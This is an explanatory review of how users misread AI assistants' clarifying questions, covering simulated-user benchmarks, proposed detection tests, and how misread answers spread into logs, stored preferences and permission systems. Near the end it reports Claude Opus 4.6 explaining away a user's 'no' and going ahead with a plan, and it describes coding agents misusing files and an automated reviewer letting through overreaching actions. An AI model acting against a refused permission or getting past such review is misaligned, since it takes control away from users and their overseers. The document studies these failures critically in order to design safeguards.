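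Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, looked at what happens after the user answers a clarifying question. They trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about company accounts. Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification when a request was ambiguous. After training, Llama asked 68% of the time and Qwen 71%. But when they rightly asked, Llama's final answers were correct only 28% of the time and Qwen's only 18%.

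Su and Healey conclude that the main difficulty is interpreting the user's reply. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because even when the models rightly answered an unambiguous question without asking for clarification, they were correct only 38% and 36% of the time. Some of the errors must come from the accounts themselves, and as Su and Healey note, a model may also have asked the wrong clarifying question. A test of misreadings would have the same problem, so it should include users who understood the question, to show how often the assistant fails even with a good answer.

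A conversation in PACIFIC shows how a misreading could go undetected in a benchmark. The accounts list stock-based compensation by type of award and by category of expense. The assistant asks what type the user means, and the user says "Sales and marketing", which is a category of expense. The assistant may have meant "type" loosely, but if it meant type of award, the user answered a different question. The reply counts as correct in the dataset either way.

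### Why simulated users don't misread

In Su and Healey's test, GPT-4o played the user. Its prompt contained the clarifying question that the assistant should have asked, the correct reply and the correct final answer. If the assistant's question meant the same as the expected one, GPT-4o had to give the correct reply. If not, it had to return "irrelevant", so it could not give a sensible answer to the wrong question.

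Other benchmarks rule out misreadings in similar ways. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tell REVOIR's simulated user, "You know what you meant." In *ClarEval* (2026), which tests coding assistants, the user is a lookup table. If the assistant asks about the order of a list, for instance, the table returns "Sort it descending." The simulated user in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) has instructions to answer only what the assistant asked. The researchers checked 667 answers to each of two assistants and found that the user had volunteered 1% of the details it gave one assistant and 3% of those it gave the other.

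*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduced RegretBench, which lets the assistant ask questions in its own words. But a program matches each question to a topic, such as gender or location, and the user's reply depends on that topic. The question's wording therefore makes no difference to the reply, as in CLEAT's model of the user.

Researchers usually treat a wrong answer from a simulated user as a defect. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports that only 4 of 312 replies were incorrect, as evidence that its simulated user is reliable. *ABISS* (2026) reports that 97.9% of the answers in an audit of 220 turns were correctly grounded in the available information. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) counts how often a simulated user violates its assigned preferences, and a user who misread a question would be counted as violating them.

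Using a simulated user whose replies fit its goal makes sense if the aim is to find out whether an assistant asks about the right things. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains an agent by rewarding questions whose answers help it. A reply that contradicts what the user wants can therefore make a good question look useless. In a small check, a simulated user with 7 billion parameters gave replies that fitted its goal in all eight cases, while one with 3 billion did so in only one. Agents trained with the smaller one asked for clarification less often when they needed it. But if real people would also have misread a question, the agent should have received a lower reward for asking it.

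Tests with real people can still miss misunderstandings if the scoring removes users' mistakes. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) compares simulated users with people on a set of customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 61% of the time with people, and 75% after the researchers excluded failures caused by the user or the test environment. The adjusted score could leave out a failure that happened because someone misread the agent's question.

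### Simulated users who make other mistakes

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) includes a prompt for simulated users to make occasional mistakes, such as typos, wrong dates, wrong information and unclear questions. The prompt doesn't mention misunderstanding the assistant.

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring whether a system notices that a user has misunderstood its question. It contains 6,120 conversations with six types of user. When the assistant asks for the details of a three-day trip, one type gives precise details, another says "Somewhere in Japan in early spring," and a third asks instead whether Japan is safe. A fourth wants a cheap trip and then a fancy one, a fifth wants to stay in Kyoto near the Eiffel Tower, and the last refuses to choose. None of these users misreads the question.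 The one who mentions the Eiffel Tower has a false belief about Kyoto, which is clear from the answer.

The benchmark measures how often a model correctly chooses between asking a question and answering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly in 96% of turns with off-topic users and 94% with factually wrong ones, but in only 37% with precise users. Qwen2.5 7B had the opposite pattern, with 97% for precise users and 39% for factually wrong ones. Averaging across all six user types would hide this difference.

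Both benchmarks would also penalise an assistant for checking an answer that seemed clear. Luo and colleagues would count the check as excessive clarification, and RegretBench deducts points for questions asked after the user's intent is effectively settled. Ta and colleagues even tested a prompt that instructs the assistant not to confirm an answer the user has already given. Since none of these users misreads a question, a check can only waste their time. An assistant trained to do well on these benchmarks may learn not to check at all.

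### A direct test

A direct test would give each simulated user a hidden preference, then have the assistant ask a question with two plausible readings. Some users would understand it as intended and others would misread it. For the layover question, combining preference and reading gives four kinds of user.

| Hidden preference | How the user reads "Do you mind a layover?" | Answer | Correct outcome |
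|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a stop | As meant | "No" | Show all flights |
| Accepts a stop | "Is a layover all right?" | "Yes" | Show all flights |
| Wants no stops | As meant | "Yes" | Show only nonstop flights |
| Wants no stops | "Is a layover all right?" | "No" | Show only nonstop flights |

The two users who say "Yes" form a matched pair. One has misread the question, while the other has stated a true preference, though one that may be rare among similar users. If the assistant sees the same information about both, it will challenge them equally often, so across such pairs it can't catch more misreadings than it raises false alarms. But the pairs can show whether its check works. When the assistant says "I will hide every flight with a stop", the first user should object and the second should agree.

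To measure detection, the test also needs pairs with other evidence. For example, the user who misread the question could later open a one-stop flight that saves only $10, while the other user opens nonstop flights. In another version, the user who misread it could add "I'd love a few hours in Lisbon", while the other adds "I worry about missing the connection". The results would show how much evidence an assistant needs before it notices the misunderstanding.

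The easiest way to create a misreading is to change the question before the simulated user sees it. For example, the assistant asks "Do you mind a layover?", a program replaces this with "Is a layover all right?", and the simulated user answers the new question honestly. Telling a language model to misunderstand the question might work less well, because the model might exaggerate the mistake and make it obvious.

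The program must also set what the user understands when the assistant checks. If the assistant repeats the original question, the program should usually make the same replacement. If the assistant states what it will do, most users should see that sentence unchanged. If the program showed every check unchanged, repeating the question would look as effective as stating what the assistant will do.

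Simulated users shouldn't always correct the assistant's mistakes. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out tasks, has a "lazy, passive" user who may correct the agent but doesn't have to, and who stays silent when in doubt. A user like this would leave many misreadings for the assistant to find.

One version of the test could give every system the same question to ask, so that they all face the same misreadings. Another could let each system word its own question. A system that asked "Should I include flights with a stop?" might then prevent the misunderstanding, and should get credit for doing so.

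### What to measure

Four measures would cover the main ways an assistant can succeed or fail:

- the share of misread answers that it challenges before acting
- the share of correctly understood answers that it challenges, which is the false alarm rate
- the number of extra turns it uses
- how often the final outcome matches the hidden preference

The final outcome alone isn't enough to measure whether a system notices a misunderstanding. When Ta and colleagues made simulated users contradict themselves, Llama 4 Maverick's success rate fell only from 77.5% to 76.9%, but its average number of clarifying turns rose from 1.6 to 2.5. Another model, K2-Think V2, identified the user's intent 74% of the time but had by far the worst overall score because its conversations were so long and costly.

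The results also depend on how common misreadings are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are misreadings, and an assistant catches 80% of them with a false alarm rate of 10%. It challenges 40 misreadings and 95 correct answers. That makes 135 challenges, of which only 40, or 30%, are justified. In general, if m is the share of answers that are misreadings, c the share of those that the assistant catches and f the false alarm rate, the share of challenges that are justified is

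mc / [mc + (1 − m)f].

The next table applies this to the same assistant with different numbers of misreadings.

| Misreadings per 1,000 answers | Misreadings caught | False alarms | Justified challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

A benchmark in which half the users misread would make this assistant look far more accurate than it would be in practice. But with only 50 misreadings, the measured catch rate would have a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 3.5 points for 500. Researchers could therefore include many misreadings, then use the formula to estimate the results at a realistic rate.

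Being wrong in 70% of challenges may be acceptable if a challenge is only a short check. In the earlier layover example, acting on a misreading cost the user 40 times as much as answering one more question, and a check corrected 80% of misreadings. The 135 checks would then cost 135 and prevent a loss of

40 × 0.8 × 40 = 1,280.

Checking all 1,000 answers would prevent a loss of 1,600 but cause one of 1,000, so the net benefit would be about half as large. Silently reversing the 135 answers instead would prevent a loss of 1,600 on the misreadings but cause one of 3,800 on the correct answers, assuming each mistake causes the same loss. The test therefore needs to record what the assistant does after it detects a possible misreading.

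Researchers should also report false alarm rates separately for people with common and rare preferences. In the earlier group where 10% of users mind layovers, all the false alarms involved those users, and an overall rate of 10% would not show this.

The test should also include a system that checks every answer, one that checks none, and one that checks as many answers as the assistant does but picks them at random. As with the timed explanations in the interview experiments, only a gain over random checking would show that the assistant is detecting misunderstandings.

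### Do simulated misreadings resemble real ones?

Even simulated users who read every question correctly behave differently from people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 service tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. On an index from 0 to 100 of how closely users resembled people in their behaviour, results and ratings, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while different groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulated users were too cooperative, showed too little real uncertainty and tended to change course when the agent made a mistake instead of objecting. More capable models weren't necessarily more realistic. *TRACER* (2026) also finds that simulated users are often too cooperative and lack the typos and incomplete sentences of real ones.

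The choice of simulated user can also change an agent's score. In Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues' *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the same agent completed 67.0% of retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A test of misreadings would probably be at least as sensitive to this choice, because the kinds of mistakes the simulated user makes would affect every result.

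If a language model invents the misreadings, it will include only those it can think of, so a detector built on the same model may find them easily and still miss the mistakes that people make. A collection of real misreadings would reduce this problem. In *Why and When* (2023), people planned trips in a chat with a human operator who played the search assistant. The operator asked one of them, "what is the trip for?", and the person answered "winter break". The operator had wanted to know the purpose, so they then asked whether the trip was for a vacation or something else. The answer was reasonable, and a model asked to invent a misunderstanding might not have thought of it.

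### Giving real people fictional preferences

Researchers could collect many more examples by giving people fictional scenarios, as in the survey experiments with receipts and floor lamps. A card might tell a participant that they are flying to Lisbon on a tight budget and are happy to change planes. If the assistant asks "Do you mind a layover?" and the participant says "Yes", the researchers know that something went wrong, even if nobody noticed during the conversation.

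Zhou and colleagues' study shows that this is practical on a fairly large scale, since their participants also acted out written instructions. The conversations from the study may already contain misreadings. Researchers could look for answers to the agent that contradicted the instructions, then examine how the person might have understood the question.

A contradiction alone wouldn't prove a misreading, because the participant might have forgotten the card or clicked without thinking. To allow for this, researchers could ask a random half of the participants "Should I leave out flights with a stop?" and compare how often each group contradicted the card, as in the wording tests described earlier. They could also ask participants what they thought the question meant, waiting until after the task because asking earlier might make participants read it more carefully.

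The participants should be varied. Seshadri and colleagues found that agents completed 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated users were also a less accurate guide to results for the second group, with an average error of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for the first. The study doesn't show whether misread questions contributed to these differences, but it suggests that test results from one group may not hold for another.

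People may read more carefully when they know researchers are watching, or less carefully because the trip isn't real. The experiment would therefore be better for collecting realistic mistakes than for estimating how often they happen in everyday use. To estimate that, a provider would still need to compare different wordings among its own users.

The recorded answers could be used to test later systems. Each system would see the same conversations up to the user's answer and decide whether to challenge it. This would be enough to measure how often a system catches misunderstandings and how often it raises false alarms. Measuring the extra turns and the final outcome would require live participants, because a recording can't show how the person would have replied to a new check. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' human test of REVOIR's simulated user has this limitation. People read finished conversations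 and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them, and they agreed with the simulated user in 81% of 89 cases. But the simulated user had already answered all the assistant's questions, so the people judging had no chance to misread one.

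## What happens when a misreading goes unnoticed

The traveller who misreads "Do you mind a layover?" and answers "Yes" gets the wrong flights, but the mistake can spread beyond that search. Anyone who checks the conversation log will think the traveller objects to layovers. If the assistant remembers preferences, it may still be hiding flights with a stop next month. If the company learns from its logs, it may use the same "Yes" to train or test its next model. Only the traveller knows what they meant, and they usually see only the search results.

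### Whether users check the result

The traveller's best chance to catch the mistake is when the flights appear. Zheng and colleagues tested how carefully people check an assistant's answer after it has asked them questions. They gave 180 people three everyday tasks each, such as choosing an apartment or getting a smart lock installed. The assistant answered half of the participants straight away and asked the other half two clarifying questions first.

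Each task contained three smaller decisions, and each decision combined a fixed requirement with a personal preference. For example, the smart lock had to be in place within a week, but people could choose to install it themselves or have someone else do it. The requirements stayed on the screen throughout. Each person received three answers, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. Someone who preferred to install the lock themselves might get a plan that allowed this but relied on a two-week delivery.

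| Measure | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| "The assistant understood what mattered to me" (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

People who had answered questions spent less time reviewing even the correct answers. They accepted correct answers 15 percentage points more often than the other group and faulty ones 13 points more often, so the questions seem to have made them more willing to accept any answer, but not much worse at telling correct answers from faulty ones. They named the planted error in 30% of faulty answers, compared with 38% in the other group, but neither this difference nor the difference in general trust in the assistant was statistically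 significant.

The location of the error also mattered. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty answer when the error was in a decision the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They identified 23% of the errors close to a question and 37% of the others.

Nobody in this study misread a question, and none of the planted errors contradicted people's answers, so it is only an inference that users check least where a misread question caused an error. Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. Being asked about a decision may make it feel settled, in which case the traveller would have little reason to think about layovers again. Or people may relax because they see their own choice in the answer. The traveller wouldn't have that reassurance after a misreading, because they agreed to a stop and the list has none. The experiment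 can't separate the two explanations, because the assistant always followed the preferences people gave.

Users who only vaguely suspect a problem may not act on it. At the end of the study, the researchers explained each planted error and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants who said they had noticed the error had accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who said they had only suspected a problem and 92% for those who had noticed nothing. Hindsight may have affected these answers, but they suggest that a traveller who only finds the fares a bit high may book anyway.

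### Cases outside the laboratory

Proving that a user misread a machine's question is hard because it requires evidence of what the user meant. In the best-known case of a false confirmation, the machine misheard. In May 2018, a woman near Portland, Oregon, learned that her Amazon Echo had recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of her husband's employees in Seattle. Pullen (2018) reports in *Amazon Explains Why Woman's Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded* that the employee phoned and told her to unplug her devices.

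CBS News, in *Amazon: Alexa Echo sent recorded conversation*, quotes the company's explanation. The device misheard a word in a conversation as "Alexa" and then interpreted some of what followed as a request to send a message. It asked aloud, "To whom?", and matched the background talk to a name in the contact list. It then asked whether that name was right and interpreted more background talk as "right". By this account, nobody in the house was answering Alexa. The final check failed because background talk supplied both the name and the confirmation. Similarly, a user who skims a question may also skim the check that follows.

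For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about coding agents and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did something different. The interviewee may have misread the request, or the agent may not have done what it said it would. Of the survey respondents asked about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. Skimming makes misreadings likely, but the survey didn't measure how many occurred.

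*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 31 of them, the approval request gave the user too little information about what a command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the file it runs can contain any instructions. The reports establish that such requests were uninformative, but not what each user believed when they approved one. Across all causes, 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved some permanent loss.

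*Application of a Web-based Self-assessment Triage Tool During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes a symptom-checking website that asked people whether their symptoms were getting worse quickly. The question was meant to identify people who might need a hospital, yet about as many answered yes as no. The researchers suspect that many users interpreted the question too broadly, and that the site therefore told people to call the emergency number when they didn't need to. They had no medical examinations to confirm this.

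*Patients' Experiences With Using a Digital Platform for Chat-Based Consultation*, a Swedish interview study, describes a different problem, non-understanding, in which patients knew they were unsure. One asked, "What kind of stuff am I answering?" Patients worried that a wrong answer would lead them into the wrong series of questions with no way back, and several had to log out and start again.

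### The record that the user agreed

Once the assistant has acted, the log contains a question, an answer and an action that fits the answer. If the traveller later complains about the price, the company can point out that the traveller answered "Yes".

An experiment on permissions shows that such a record can prove little. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing to allow each kind, forbid it or decide each time. In this group, the agent carried out 148 unrequested actions, 133 of which users had approved when it asked.

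A log would therefore show explicit consent for 90% of the actions that went too far. The approvals would look the same whether users understood the request and welcomed the extra help, misunderstood it, or clicked without thinking.

Other software may then rely on these approvals. Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a second model reviews risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this reviewer let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having already consented. An earlier approval of a similar action could be enough to cause this error.

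The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not Claude's text, which Anthropic removes so that Claude can't talk the reviewer into approving something. If Claude asks a question in ordinary text, the reviewer presumably receives the user's "Yes" without the question, and is even less likely than Claude to notice that the user misread it.

### When the answer becomes a stored preference

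A single answer can also apply to later actions. Zhong and colleagues show a case in which a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in one file. Codex displays a dense script and offers the option "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". The command "sed -i" edits files directly, so the option isn't limited to that word or file. As with Claude's "approve and remember", a user who chooses it to allow one change also approves later ones.

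Some systems generalise from users' answers. Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, which uses developers' decisions to learn when a coding agent should ask for their input, and another system that predicts people's choices about data access from their earlier ones. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve out of fatigue. A third of their respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. Answers to misread questions are also unreliable evidence of what people prefer, and a system that learns to stop asking won't receive a later answer that contradicts the first.

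Storing an answer makes a check more worthwhile. The earlier rule recommended a check when the probability of a misreading exceeded c / (sL), where c is the cost of the check, s its chance of success and L the loss from acting on a misreading. If the stored answer governs n searches and the user never notices the mistake, the threshold becomes

c / (s × n × L).

With the earlier values, a check is worthwhile when the chance of a misreading is above about 3% for a single search, but for ten searches that threshold falls to about 0.3%. An assistant that uses an answer for today's search without checking it might therefore still need to check before saving it.

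### When the answer becomes data

Misread answers can distort what a company believes about its users. Suppose that 10% of a group mind layovers and 10% misread the question. The share of "Yes" answers is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%,

so the logs make the preference look almost twice as common as it is.

The distorted figure also makes later misreadings harder to detect. Because the true share is 10%, a "Yes" from this group has a 50% chance of being a misreading. An assistant that assumes the true share is 18% will calculate a chance of only 34%.

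Users' reactions can mislead a company too. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who had answered questions accepted more faulty answers and reported greater satisfaction. A company that trained an assistant to maximise acceptance or satisfaction could therefore reward it for asking questions even when its answers were no more accurate. This is a prediction, because Zheng and colleagues didn't train a model on their data.

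Companies already use some of their users' permission decisions as test data. Anthropic collected the 52 actions for its test from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. There is no evidence that any employee misread a request, but even a few such cases would matter in a set this small. The reviewer missed 17% of the actions, or about nine. Suppose employees had refused three of those nine only because they misread the request, and actually wanted the actions. Anthropic would then have counted three correct decisions as failures, and the true miss rate would be 6 out of 49, or 12%.

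### When the system explains away a real answer

A system that looks for misreadings can also mistake an unwelcome answer for one. In March 2026, a programmer who posts as bretonium (2026) published an exchange with Claude Opus 4.6, which newer Claude models have since replaced. Claude asked whether it should implement a plan, and the user replied "no". In its reasoning, Claude suggested that the user was objecting to the request for permission and meant "just do it, stop asking". It took the programming tool's recent switch from planning to building as confirmation and decided to go ahead.

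Other users replied with similar stories, though these don't show how often it happens. Here Claude misread the user, but it reasoned the way a misreading detector does, by looking for another question that the answer might fit. A model can find such a question for almost any refusal if it searches long enough.

The designers of the COVID-19 website had good reason to suspect that many people who said their symptoms were quickly getting worse had misunderstood the question. If the designers had ignored those answers for that reason, they would have prevented some unnecessary emergency calls, but they might also have told people who really were getting worse quickly to stay at home.

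An agent that suspects a misreading can reasonably check or wait, but it shouldn't take an action the user has refused. If a user misreads a permission request and says "No", waiting usually causes only a short delay. If they meant "No" and the agent deletes their files anyway, the loss may be permanent. The software around the model can enforce the refusal by blocking changes to files until the user approves them, so the outcome doesn't depend on how the model interprets the "No".

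Repeated checks can also wear down a refusal. Suppose a user who objects has a 5% chance of saying "Yes" each time, through a slip or impatience. If the assistant keeps asking until it gets a "Yes", the chance that it has one after five attempts is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

The agent should therefore check once, in clearer words, and accept the answer. Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting users say whether they are rejecting a single action or a whole approach. If the agent knows the user has ruled out the approach, it has no reason to propose a slightly different version of it. This would particularly help people with rare preferences, because their true answers are the most likely to look like mistakes.

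### Safeguards that work without detection

Making actions reversible is the most direct way to limit the damage from a misreading the assistant never suspects. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes separately and leaves the original files alone until the user accepts the changes. The user can see which files the agent created, changed or deleted, and can discard the changes. A user who misread "Should I delete the old version?" would still have both versions and a second chance to notice the mistake.

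In a test of YoloFS on 11 tasks where a command had a hidden harmful effect, agents found and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agents kept the changes because they seemed to fit the task, but the user could still reject them before they became final. An undetected misreading would resemble these three tasks, because the agent would believe it was doing what the user wanted. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and needed less input from users.

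How much an undo option helps depends on whether the user notices the mistake. If m is the chance of a misreading, d the chance that the user notices in time, u the cost of undoing the action and L the loss otherwise, the expected loss is

m × [d × u + (1 − d) × L].

Suppose users misread the AI's question 10% of the time, and each misreading causes a loss of 40 if it goes uncorrected, or 1 if the user undoes the result. Without an undo option, the expected loss per question is 4. With one, it falls to about 2 if half of the users who misread the question notice the mistake, and to about 0.9 if 80% do. Removing the loss from undoing would reduce this by at most another 0.1, so it would be better to make the mistake easier to notice.

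Some actions can't be undone. An agent can restore a deleted file from a copy, but Amazon couldn't make the employee in Seattle forget the recording. YoloFS therefore requires permission before an agent reads sensitive files. Milco, in *Proceed Without Asking*, quotes similar instructions, apparently from Claude Code, which tell the agent to carry out reversible actions without asking if they follow from the request, and to stop for destructive ones. Milco objects that the instructions also falsely tell the agent that the user isn't watching and can't answer. A user who is present may prefer to be asked even about an action that can be undone.

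A visible record of what the assistant inferred can help users notice a mistake. It should include the question, the answer and the conclusion, such as "On 3 March I asked 'Do you mind a layover?' and you said 'Yes', so I hide flights with a stop." An entry with only "Prefers nonstop flights" would hide the inference and make a guess look like something the user had said. Zheng and colleagues recommend showing which requirements the assistant has checked, but warn that marking a whole topic as "covered" could make people even less likely to look at it. They also suggest that the system check its own work more closely wherever it has asked a question, to make up for the user's reduced attention.

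Companies can also limit what an answer covers and how long it lasts. A "Yes" to one edit could apply only to that file unless the user separately asks for more. Similarly, when a user switches Anthropic's Claude Code to auto mode, it suspends saved permissions that would let the agent run almost any code but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

Stored preferences can expire, but asking the same question again may not help much. Suppose 1,000 travellers make ten trips each, 10% misread the layover question and nobody notices. If the assistant keeps their first answers, 100 people get the wrong flights on all ten trips, which makes 1,000 bad searches. If it asks the same question again after five trips and 10% misread it again, the total is still 1,000. If it instead asks "Should I keep hiding flights with a stop?" and only 2% misread this, the total falls to

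100 × 5 + 20 × 5 = 600.

Letting answers expire also catches people who have changed their minds, but the agent then has to ask more questions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents are better than most research proposals at letting users update their permissions, but warns that frequent prompts can lead people to ignore warnings or grant too much. Permission to delete files should therefore expire quickly, while a preference for aisle seats can last for years, with an option beside the seat map to change it.
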